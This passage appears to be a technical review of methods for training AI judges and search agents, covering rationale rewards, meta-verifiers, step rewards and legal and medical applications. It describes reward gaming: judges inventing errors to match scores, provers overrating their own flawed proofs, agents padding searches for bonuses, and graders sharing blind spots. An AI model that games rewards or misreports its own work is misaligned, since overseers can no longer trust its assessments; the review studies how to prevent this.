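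Lai and colleagues also used their judges to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 59.1 with the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge, 59.4 with the verdict-only judge and 61.7 with the R-Align judge. Across the judges they tried, this average correlated much more strongly with the share of HelpSteer3 cases where both verdict and rationale passed (0.95) than with accuracy (0.37). However, they tried only a few judges, and the accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation.

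Another group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), found no benefit from the RationaleRM reward in *EnGRICH*. They trained judges with the reward and compared them with verdict-only judges on seven benchmarks. With a Qwen model, both kinds of judge averaged 65.9%. With a Gemma model, the judge trained with the reward averaged 66.6% and the verdict-only judge averaged 67.4%. A model trained with the first Gemma judge also did no better than one trained with the second. The comparison is unequal, because the reward needs human explanations and only 12,000 of the 60,000 training cases had them, while the verdict-only judges used all 60,000. The human reasons may therefore have made up for much of the missing data.

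Li and colleagues' own method trains a second model to write a checklist for cases that have no human explanation. A right verdict earns 1 plus a bonus for covering the checklist, so a judge with good but unlisted reasons still gets most of the reward. Their judges averaged 69.2% and 70.3%. The method also has the judge retry cases where every attempt failed, so the milder penalty may not explain the difference.

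### Learning from the explanation word by word

Hong and colleagues use human explanations without scoring a list of reasons at all. In their method, called self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student judges two answers without help. The teacher is the same model with the human explanation in view, and at each position in the student's text it produces its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

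loss = average over positions of KL(student ‖ teacher)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The judge gets feedback on each choice of words, including where it decides what to assess, instead of one score for the whole attempt.

Not all of this feedback is equally useful. Hong and colleagues compare the uncertainty, or entropy H, of the student and the teacher at each position:

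ΔH = H(student) − H(teacher)

A high ΔH means the explanation made the teacher more certain. For example, after a grader wrote that an answer "correctly includes" something, the teacher put 97% of its probability on "Correctness" as the next criterion. A negative ΔH means the explanation made the teacher less certain. In a story-writing case, the student put 83% of its probability on "Originality", but the grader had asked for factually verifiable details, and the teacher spread its probability over words such as "Correctness", "Error" and "Fidelity".

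The researchers suspected that the first kind of feedback teaches the judge to memorise particular words, so they trained it only on the 30% of positions with the lowest ΔH. Their 30-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.5% on two benchmarks, compared with 80.2% when trained on every position, 79.6% when trained on a random 30%, and 79.2% when trained only on the positions with the highest ΔH.

A judge trained with the verdict reward averaged 80.3%. Self-distillation helped most where the judge has to work out what matters, raising accuracy from 74.1% to 80.5% on chat and from 71.8% to 79.2% on a test of factual accuracy. In mathematics, where the criterion is obvious, it tied on one benchmark and trailed on the other, 84.2% to 87.4%. On RM-Bench, self-distillation scored 87.8%, slightly above the 87.1% that Wang and colleagues reported for RationaleRM, but the two judges had different training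 setups and the gap is too small to rank the methods.

Self-distillation has no separate reward for the verdict. The teacher's explanation usually makes clear which answer won, so the teacher's guidance can shape the verdict as well as the reasons. Self-distillation may therefore avoid the contradictions that came from rewarding reasons alone, but it depends on explanations that identify what decided the case.

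### Do the reasons lead to the verdict?

High rationale consistency shows that a judge's reasons resemble human reasons, but not that they caused the verdict. The judge writes its reasons first, so they could influence the verdict, but it may already favour one answer when it starts writing. *Judging the Justification* (2026) raises the related objection that reference explanations don't necessarily establish that a rationale supports its verdict, and it describes a way to check rationales without them.

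The accuracy gains are the best evidence that judges learned more than human-sounding phrases. RM-Bench and JudgeBench score only the verdict, so copying the graders' wording wouldn't obviously help. A more natural explanation is that a judge has to find a fault before it can name it reliably. For example, counting an advertisement's characters helps a judge say that it is too long, and the count then bears on the verdict. Hong and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their judge improved when they dropped the positions where the teacher strongly favored particular words.

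The product reward could have produced the gains even if the written reasons have little influence on the verdicts, because it lets the judge learn from cases where all its verdicts are right and gives less credit to lucky guesses. The *R-Align* results suggest that the connection between reasons and verdicts is loose. Compared with the verdict reward, R-Align cut the 14-billion-parameter judge's unsupported right verdicts on HelpSteer3 by more than a third, but accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.3%. If the written reasons largely determined the verdicts, such a big change in the reasons would probably have changed more of the verdicts. The labels may have limited the improvement, though, since even the best model Lai and colleagues tested agreed with only 79.9% of them.

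A low score is ambiguous too, because human lists leave out valid reasons. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, the verdict-only judge correctly pointed out that the losing answer misspelled a video game character's name, but it scored zero because this wasn't one of the graders' three reasons. In the advertising case, the user never said whether the limit of 100 meant characters or words, and a judge that assumed it meant words would have found no violation. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can be valid, but they think this matters little in practice because strong models usually agree with their references.

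Testing whether the reasons caused a verdict requires changing them and seeing whether the verdict changes. Even without that test, specific reasons are useful because readers can check a claim like "A goes over 100 characters," but not one like "B is more engaging."

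## Having a second model check the judge's reasons

A second model, called a meta-verifier, can also check a judge's specific complaints. It reads the work under review and the judge's analysis, then checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the verdict. Its rating can become part of the judge's reward.

### The right score for an invented error

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge of mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The judge describes the problems it finds in a proof and gives its own score s′. At first it earned

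R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mathematicians' score, and R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 if not.

Under this reward, a judge can still earn the full amount on a flawed proof by giving the right score and reporting errors that don't exist. Because there are only three possible scores, a judge can give 0 to a proof that seems bad and make up a reason.

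To close the loophole, the researchers had mathematicians rate the judge's analyses as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings, then trained the judge further with the reward

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. An analysis gets 0 if all the problems it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly worded or its score doesn't fit the problems it found.

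Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. An invented proof factors the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1), then uses the fact that one of these numbers must be even to conclude that the product is divisible by 6. The conclusion is true, but the argument proves only divisibility by 2, so the mathematicians give it 0. Here is what five analyses of this proof would earn.

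| Problem the judge reports | Judge's score | Reward without meta-verifier | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even number need not be divisible by 6 (real) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The factoring is wrong (invented) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The real error, treated as minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

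Without the meta-verifier, the first three analyses earn the same reward. In the last row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to an analysis that missed the error, because its instructions are to pass any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. The judge earns nothing in that row only because the mathematicians' score shows that the proof is flawed.

The incentives are different for a proof that deserves 0.5. A judge that can't find the flaw earns 0.5 by reporting no errors and giving a score of 1. It earns 0 if it gives the correct score but justifies that score with an invented flaw. The reward therefore discourages inventing flaws, even when the score is correct.

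Shao and colleagues applied the same idea to the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They set the reward to weight the proof's quality at 0.76 and the self-assessment's quality at 0.24. A proof that scores zero still earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes its errors, but nothing if the model claims it is correct.

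### What the higher ratings can show

On proofs kept out of training, the average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier produced these ratings and supplied the reward, so the increase shows that the judge learned to write analyses the meta-verifier rates highly. Mathematicians would have to rate the new analyses to determine whether the judge also reported fewer nonexistent errors, and Shao and colleagues give no such ratings.

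The unchanged accuracy makes it less likely that the judge improved its ratings by reporting no errors in flawed proofs, since that would have moved its scores away from the mathematicians'.

The complete system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human scored 90. Mathematicians checked these proofs. The researchers don't report results for a version trained without the meta-verifier, so we don't know how much it contributed.

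Proof judges can also improve a lot when nobody checks whether the errors they report are real. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded only the verdict, and the accuracy of their 32-billion-parameter judge rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. They needed a second model to keep training stable, because even random verdicts are right half the time and the reward sometimes reinforced repetitive or broken reasoning that reached the right verdict by chance. In the failures they inspected, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps of the first signs of trouble. The second model cancels the reward when the reasoning repeats itself, wanders off topic or jumps to a conclusion. It doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent account of an invented error would pass.

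### Grading reasons against an expert's notes

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a right verdict on a proof comes with the wrong reasons. They collected 888 proofs that models had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems. Experts read each proof to the end, explained what was wrong, and marked the first fatal error and any minor errors before it.

One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. The argument is that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle. The fatal error is that the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step also has a sign problem, which is easy to fix. A judge that rejected the proof only because of the sign would reach the right verdict but miss the main problem.

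Kong and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a meta-verifier to compare each judge's analysis with the experts' notes. An analysis that matches the notes scores 1. One that identifies the fatal error but misses minor ones or adds a few false complaints scores 0.75. A correct rejection with poor reasons scores 0.5, and a wrong verdict scores 0.

Across eleven model configurations, the average score on invalid proofs was 57.5% when only the verdict counted and 45.2% when the reasons counted too, a drop of 12.3 points. Balanced F1, which combines the scores on valid and invalid proofs, fell by 9.0 points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

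The 12.3-point drop understates how often the judges gave imperfect reasons, because a correct rejection can lose at most half its credit. To lose that many points, the judges must have given imperfect reasons for about 25 of every 100 invalid proofs, or more than two-fifths of those they correctly rejected. If many of the shortfalls were minor, the number is higher. Scores on valid proofs hardly changed, because a valid proof has no error for the judge to identify.

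The meta-verifier agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, but it was given the experts' notes and only had to compare two texts. When the same model judged the proofs without notes, it rejected just 38.7% of the invalid ones. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well a meta-verifier like the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2* works, since that one has to decide for itself whether a reported error is real.

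Kong and colleagues also used these ratings as a reward. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 sets of expert notes, adding one component at a time, and tested it on 94 proofs kept out of training. The table gives scores for the verdicts only.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
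| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| Plus more difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Plus repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Plus a requirement that eight separate checks all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the reasons raised balanced F1 by 2.6 points over the verdict reward. The judge rejected 4.8 percentage points more of the invalid proofs, a difference of fewer than five proofs on this small test. The difficult proofs were mostly wrong, so training on them had pushed the judge towards rejecting everything. The researchers had models fix about 1,200 faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, and adding these correct examples raised balanced F1 by 12.7 points. Rewarding the reasons seems to have helped the verdicts a little, but the mix of valid and invalid proofs mattered more.

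### Checking reasons without an expert's notes

Expert notes are expensive. *Judging the Justification* presents DeCert, a method that needs a label showing which of two answers is better but no explanation of why. DeCert treats the judge's rationale as a certificate for its verdict and scores the rationale on soundness, coverage and decision support.

Soundness measures whether the judge's claims are true and follow from one another. DeCert splits the rationale into claims and records which claims depend on others. A model then checks each claim against the evidence and the claims it depends on. No claim can score higher than the lowest-scoring claim it depends on, so a sensible conclusion drawn from a false observation scores badly.

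Coverage measures whether the rationale deals with the issues that matter. Another model reads the question and both answers, without seeing the rationale, and lists up to six important issues. DeCert then matches these issues to the judge's claims. Each claim can match only one issue, so a vague remark can't cover several.

Decision support measures whether the verified comparisons are enough to settle the verdict. For code and science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. DeCert counts any criterion the rationale leaves open against the verdict. If the judge shows that answer A is better on correctness and instructions but ignores the rest, the margin for A is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. On a scale from 0 to 1, that becomes (1 + 0.30)/2 = 0.65. If the judge shows only that A is more correct, the margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20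 and the score is 0.40, because the other criteria could still outweigh correctness.

The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores:

Q = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

With a geometric mean, a rationale that scores 1, 1 and 0 gets an overall score of 0, while an ordinary average would give it 0.67. A Llama judge trained with the geometric mean was right in both answer orders on 52.9% of RM-Bench cases, compared with 43.0% for one trained with the ordinary average.

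In one case, the question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly said 6.62 hours, and answer B made a unit error and said about five minutes. Two rationales supported A. The first identified the unit error and scored 0.944 for soundness, 1 for coverage and 1 for decision support, or 0.981 overall. The second called B's five minutes "factually correct" and supported A largely for its presentation. It scored 0.232 for soundness, 0.5 for coverage and 1 for decision support, or 0.488 overall.

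For training, the researchers collected eight judgments of each case. If the verdicts differed, they paired the best judgment that had the right verdict with the worst that had the wrong one. If all the verdicts were right, they paired the highest-quality rationale with the lowest, provided the gap in quality was more than 0.25. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the model more likely to produce the better text in each pair and less likely to produce the worse one. In about 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs, both judgments had the same correct verdict, so a reward based only on the verdict would have scored them equally.

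The control drew cases from the same source but selected training examples by verdict alone. Across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the Qwen3-8B judge averaged 60.9% accuracy with the control and 64.1% with DeCert. For a Llama judge, the averages were 51.2% and 54.8%. Adding the same-verdict pairs to verdict-only training also improved accuracy, though some of that gain could come from the additional training examples.

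DeCert's evidence on the quality of reasons is better than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, because one of its measures uses human reasons that played no part in training. Wang and colleagues compiled these lists of reasons for RationaleRM. Measured against them, the judge's reasons had an average precision of 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the same-verdict pairs, and 0.262 after training with them.

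The researchers also edited answers to change an important issue and checked whether the judge's rationale changed too. The Llama judge updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% afterwards. This shows that its reasons respond to what the answers contain, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that those reasons produced the verdict.

### Who checks the checker?

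A meta-verifier is also a model, so its ratings need checking too. *Grading the Graders* (2026) uses the term "trust recursion" for a chain of judges that doesn't end in a reliable check. A survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that having models check other models has limited value, because they have similar biases and mostly check judgments for consistency rather than truth.

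Shao and colleagues reply that checking a reported error is easier than finding one. In the divisibility proof, the judge has to notice a missing step, while the meta-verifier only has to confirm that 4 is even and isn't divisible by 6. If this holds generally, a meta-verifier can be more reliable than the judge without being better at math, and a moderate number of expert ratings may be enough to train it.

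Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a related idea on 32 graduates. Some answered school mathematics questions directly and were right 66.3% of the time. Those who first read two other people's answers were right 82.5% of the time, and those who also read two critiques of the answers were right 90.6% of the time. Each stage took about 15 minutes per question, but the later stages drew on more people's work. To allow for this, the researchers also took a majority vote among several direct answers. It was right 81.8% of the time, which reduces the advantage of reviewing critiques from 24 points to 9.

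The AI models they tested, which are small and old by current standards, gained much less from reviewing critiques. When both inputs at that stage were wrong, one model reached the right answer 4.8% of the time and the other 1.6%.

The reply fails when the judge doesn't report the error, because the meta-verifier then has nothing to check. This is common. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, and about two-thirds of the errors it missed were faults in the reasoning, such as unjustified leaps.

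DeCert's coverage score is meant to catch omissions, but it is the weakest part of the method. When the researchers deliberately damaged rationales, the overall score fell clearly for 89.5% of those with invented evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4% of those with key issues removed. The model that lists important issues found only 29.3% of those people had marked in 500 cases. To check for omissions, a model must find the errors itself, so the argument that checking is easier does not apply here.

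Missed errors can also get into the training labels. In the later rounds of *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the judge analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any problems the judge reported. If no analysis found a legitimate problem, the proof got a score of 1. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure.

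Repeating the analysis helps if the judge has some chance of finding the error each time. With a 10% chance and 64 independent attempts, the probability that every attempt misses it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the judge never notices a certain kind of error, more attempts don't help. The faulty proof then gets a perfect score, and the next judge earns a reward for missing the same error.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, report a case where differently trained versions of a model all missed the same error. Their system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, earned a gold-medal score at the 2026 IMO. It accepts a proof only if 16 judgments, from two versions of the model, all give it full marks. On a set of 300 mostly difficult proofs, this rule accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect ones but also rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. The two versions often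 caught each other's mistakes. But one of the 25 accepted proofs relied on a false symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. All 16 judgments gave it full marks, as did eight more from a third version.

At the competition, the system's judges overestimated its total by about two points, all on Problems 3 and 6. A separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the same mistake, which Moshkov and colleagues call a "shared blind spot". Only one of the two specialised versions learned from examples that included 52,016 meta-verification traces, but neither version rejected the refuted proof.

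More independent checks still help when errors are partly random. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Judges trained on these votes did better than judges trained on single checks that the model had critiqued and revised, although voting used more computing. Voting doesn't catch an error that most of the checks miss.

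*Grading the Graders* suggests asking what ends each particular chain, which might be a computation, a definition or an agreed standard. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a proof judge with step labels grounded in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The judge marks every step as correct or incorrect, and its reward is

R = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × R_verdict

For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of correct steps the judge marks correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it marks incorrect. Suppose two steps out of ten are wrong. A judge that finds one of them and marks no correct steps as wrong earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. If it marks every step as wrong, it earns only the 0.3 for its verdict, and if it marks every step as correct and accepts the proof, it earns nothing. The judge now loses part of its reward when it misses an error, as long as the labels include that error.

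## Rewarding each step of evidence gathering

A judge can't describe an error it never found, so a trainer may also want to reward the searching and reading that come before the rationale. A verdict reward can't single out the useful steps, because GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit.

Step rewards give each step its own credit:

advantage of a step = advantage of the whole attempt + w × credit for the step

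where w sets how much the steps count. Suppose an attempt ends in a wrong verdict and has an advantage of −1, but its second search found a useful document and earned a credit of 1. If w is 0.5, that search gets −0.5 while the other steps get −1. The hard part is deciding which steps deserve credit.

### How a bonus produces padding

The simplest scheme adds a fixed reward for each step that looks useful. Suppose a correct verdict is rewarded with 1 point and each relevant-looking search with 0.1. A judge that makes three searches and is right 80% of the time gets an average reward of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If it makes twelve searches and the extra pages distract it, lowering its accuracy to 70%, its average reward is 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9. Training therefore favours the less accurate judge. An extra search raises the average reward as long as it lowers accuracy by less than 10 percentage points.

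Making the bonus smaller has a limited effect because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If four attempts all reach the right verdict, and three of them use three searches each while the fourth uses twelve, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001.

A trainer can also penalise repetition directly. *Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that searches Chinese laws and court cases. Its reward combines scores for the answer, the quality of the queries and how well the evidence supports the answer, then subtracts points for wordiness and repeated searching. The trainer has to be able to detect repetition and set a penalty of the right size. Other methods change what the bonus rewards.

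### Paying only for new facts

One option is to score the evidence the judge has gathered before and after each step and reward the difference. This score is called a potential and written Φ. Suppose the judge is checking an answer that says a bridge opened in 1932 and was the longest in the world at the time, and Φ is 0.1 times the number of useful facts the judge has gathered.

| Step | Useful facts held | Φ | Payment |
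|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | – |
| Finds the opening date | 1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Finds the same date on another site | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Finds a longer bridge that opened in 1929 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

The sum of the payments telescopes, meaning that everything between the start and the end cancels:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

If the judges in the padding example find the same three useful facts, the nine extra searches add nothing to the reward, and the judges now earn 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0.

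Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a reward of this kind, called potential-based shaping, can leave the best policy unchanged. A policy is a way of choosing actions, and their shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount the task already applies to later rewards (1 if there is none). The proof requires Φ to be a fixed function of the state, which here means the case and the evidence gathered so far. The trainer must add F to the ordinary reward and change nothing else. If the task ends, Φ must also have the same value in every final state, normally 0. In the bridge example, giving the verdict would therefore cost 0.2, and the payments for the whole attempt would add up to 0. Since every attempt at a case then gets the same total from shaping, shaping can't change which policy is best.

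This guarantee also means that shaping can't make investigating worth more than the verdict reward already makes it. If a quick guess earns as much as a careful investigation under the verdict reward, the two remain tied after shaping, though shaping can help a judge learn sooner which searches lead to right verdicts. A trainer who wants to reward evidence for its own sake has to leave out the final deduction, and the judge may then give up some accuracy to collect more facts.

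*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses a version of this idea to train FactAgent, a model that answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. After a search, FactAgent can record short facts, such as "James Butler hit Richard Grant". The training program makes six attempts at each question, groups facts that mean the same thing, and estimates each fact's value from the results:

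value = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − share of all attempts that were right

where N is the number of attempts that recorded the fact and S is how many of those were right. Suppose three of the six attempts were right. A fact that all three recorded, and no other attempt did, is worth 3.5/4 − 0.5 = 0.375. A fact that appears only in one failed attempt is worth 0.5/2 − 0.5 = −0.25. Φ is the total value of the distinct facts held, compressed to between −1 and 1, so rewording a known fact earns nothing.

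This method doesn't need a second model to grade the steps, but it measures a fact's value only by its correlation with right answers. The formula also allows a different kind of padding, in which an attempt can earn credit by collecting new but irrelevant facts. If all six attempts fail, for example, a fact that only one of them recorded is worth 0.5/2 − 0 = 0.25. The 1999 guarantee doesn't cover this method either, because Φ changes with each group of attempts and doesn't return to a fixed value at the end.

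With these rewards, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave exactly the reference answer to 51.2% of questions across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.5% without them. The gap was wider on questions that combine several facts, at 45.8% to 31.4%. But the control is rather weak. ReSearch, another agent trained only on its answers, reached 48.0% with a model of the same size, although it could use Google. Raising w, the weight on the steps, from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the score from 51.2% to 45.2%.

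### Paying only when the answer is right

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, reward good steps only if the final answer is right. Each step of their agent either searches or relies on what the model already knows. A search counts as needless if the model gives an equivalent answer to the query without searching. A step without a search counts as bad if its reasoning or conclusion is wrong, since a search might have prevented the error. An attempt with the right answer and format earns

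R = 1 + 0.4 × (good steps / all steps)

A wrong answer earns at most 0.2, for its format.

Requiring a right answer is not enough to stop padding. If the judges in the padding example got 0.1 per search only when they were right, the one with three searches would earn 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, and the one with twelve would still earn more, at 0.7 × 2.2 = 1.54. Rewarding the share of good steps instead reverses the order. If all three of the first judge's searches are good but only three of the second judge's twelve are, they earn 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 and 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77, setting aside the format reward. But the share can be inflated too. An attempt with one good step and one bad step gets a bonus of 0.2, and adding eight trivial but true statements as steps would raise it to 0.36.

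Wu and colleagues tested the two parts of the bonus separately on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| What the bonus discourages | Right answers | Searches that were needless | Steps without a search that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no bonus) | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Needless searches | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Missing searches | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

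Discouraging only needless searches made the model rely on its memory when it should have searched. When training discouraged only missing searches, the share of needless ones barely rose, though this could have led to padding. The full bonus raised the share of right answers by 4.8 to 11.2 percentage points across six combinations of model and training method.

Two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, rate which steps are good in both training and the tests, so the last two columns partly show how well the agent learned to get good ratings from them. The right-answer column is better evidence because it depends on whether the reference answer appears in the agent's text.

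### No credit without evidence

A stricter rule comes from research on automated fact-checking. In FEVER, a collection of claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues published in 2018, a system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. For the first two labels, the system gets credit under the FEVER score only if the label is right and it returns a complete set of the sentences that human annotators marked as evidence. Only the first five sentences it returns count, so a system can't succeed by returning everything.

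FEVER uses this rule for testing, while FactAgent uses a weaker form of it in training. If FactAgent answers before recording any facts, it gets 0 for the answer even if the answer is right. This discourages answering from memory, but recording a single irrelevant fact satisfies the rule. FEVER's version requires the right evidence, so people have to list that evidence in advance. Good evidence missing from the list gets no credit, much as RationaleRM gives no credit for valid reasons that the human graders left out.

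The label "not enough information" needs no evidence, since no sentence can show that Wikipedia lacks something. A judge that accepts a program because it found no fault similarly has little to cite. If a trainer demands evidence for rejections but not for acceptances, an unsure judge earns more reward by accepting. When the program is equally likely to be right or wrong, accepting earns 0.5 on average, while rejecting without evidence earns 0.

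### Legal decisions

Two legal studies come closer to judging because their models have to decide a case. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, had models predict how Korean courts decided civil and administrative cases. The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claim but did no searching. To grade them, the researchers used a language model to turn each court judgment into a tree of issues. In one dispute over a life insurance payment, the insurer's duty to pay depended on whether the death was an accident, which depended on whether its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external.

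Their dataset, LEGIT, scores each prediction out of 10. The model gets 5 points for the right final order, up to 2 for raising the issues the court considered, and up to 3 for deciding them as the court did. Training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on this score raised its average from 4.02 to 4.77, while training it only on the final order raised the average to 4.31. The comparison favours the first model, since the test measures what its training rewarded. But the first model also got more final orders right than the model trained only on them, which is better evidence that rewarding the intermediate issues helped. The researchers trained each version only once.

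The model was rewarded for raising issues, but after training it raised fewer of the court's issues, even though it lost no points for raising one and deciding it wrongly. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid doubtful issues because a mistake on one could lead to wrong conclusions higher up the tree. An AI judge with this habit could skip the checks that matter most.

The researchers also tested the graders. Two groups of lawyers agreed closely on the scores (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Scores from GPT and Gemini models matched the lawyers' scores less closely (0.62 to 0.74), and the Gemini model that graded the final tests tended to give scores that were too high.

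In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict prison terms in Chinese criminal cases. The model can search statutes, legal books, past judgments and sentencing guidelines. In one fraud case, a man had taken 50,000 yuan. The model found that guidelines in Hunan province class this amount as "huge", which means a sentence of three to ten years. It correctly predicted three years because the man had confessed and the victim had forgiven him. An older system that missed the local guideline predicted one to two years.

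Before predicting a sentence, the model lists the factors that should affect it, and a larger Qwen model scores the list. The reward is

R = 0.8 × (1 if the sentence falls in the right range, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (score for the factors)

With the reward for factors, the model chose the right one of ten ranges in 38.4% of cases after 140 training steps, compared with 36.2% when its reward depended only on the sentence, a difference of about 37 cases out of 1,698. Accuracy was higher with the reward for factors at every checkpoint after training began, by 1.1 to 3.9 points, so the reward probably helped a little. Limiting the searches to statutes lowered accuracy more, to 35.1%.

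This experiment rewards the use of evidence more than the search for it, because the second model grades the factors and not the individual searches. Chen and colleagues compared the second model's scores with ratings from three legal experts in 200 cases. The correlation was 0.59, close to the 0.64 among the experts. When GPT-4o was the grader, the correlation was only 0.32, so the choice of grader matters.

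### Medical questions and web research

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) grade each step of a medical investigation. They worked with clinicians to write yes-or-no criteria for asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. They grade a search on different criteria from a final answer. In one case, the model had to count a patient's signs of a severe inflammatory reaction. The trained model searched for the exact thresholds for those signs, while an untrained one looked up the patient's underlying infection.

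Each step gets credit only if it meets the criteria better than other steps taken in a similar position, so adding more steps of average quality earns no credit. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks for this method and for one that spreads a single score for the whole investigation over all its steps.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
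| Answer reward only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Plus criteria, scored for the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Plus criteria, scored for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |
| Imitation, then answer reward only | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Imitation, then criteria for the whole attempt | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Imitation, then criteria for each step | 47.1% | 59.5% |

The same criteria helped much more when they were used to reward individual steps. The advantage over the answer reward was smaller for models that had first imitated successful investigations by DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because they had already learned some of the same habits. For the larger model trained without imitation, more than half of the 4.7-point gain came from a single benchmark of medical calculations.

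A small Gemini model graded the steps during training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such graders are imperfect and that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims. The rise in accuracy makes it unlikely that the models learned only to satisfy the grader's criteria, but it doesn't show that the grader assessed each step correctly.

*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests usefulness more concretely. It builds each training question from a chain of facts, so the facts that lead to the answer are known in advance. One question connects a concert tour, a film about a US president and an article on African literature, and has a list of seven facts. The first step to find a listed fact earns 1/7, and finding the same fact again earns nothing. The method then compares steps from attempts that have already found the same facts, or the same number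 of facts if too few attempts match exactly.

Averaged over five web research benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.3% with the answer reward alone and 32.3% with the evidence reward. A 30-billion-parameter model went from 30.6% to 34.3%. Almost half of the smaller model's total gain came from one benchmark. Doubling the weight on the steps lowered the smaller model's average to 29.7%. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to the model focusing too much on finding facts and too little on answering the question.

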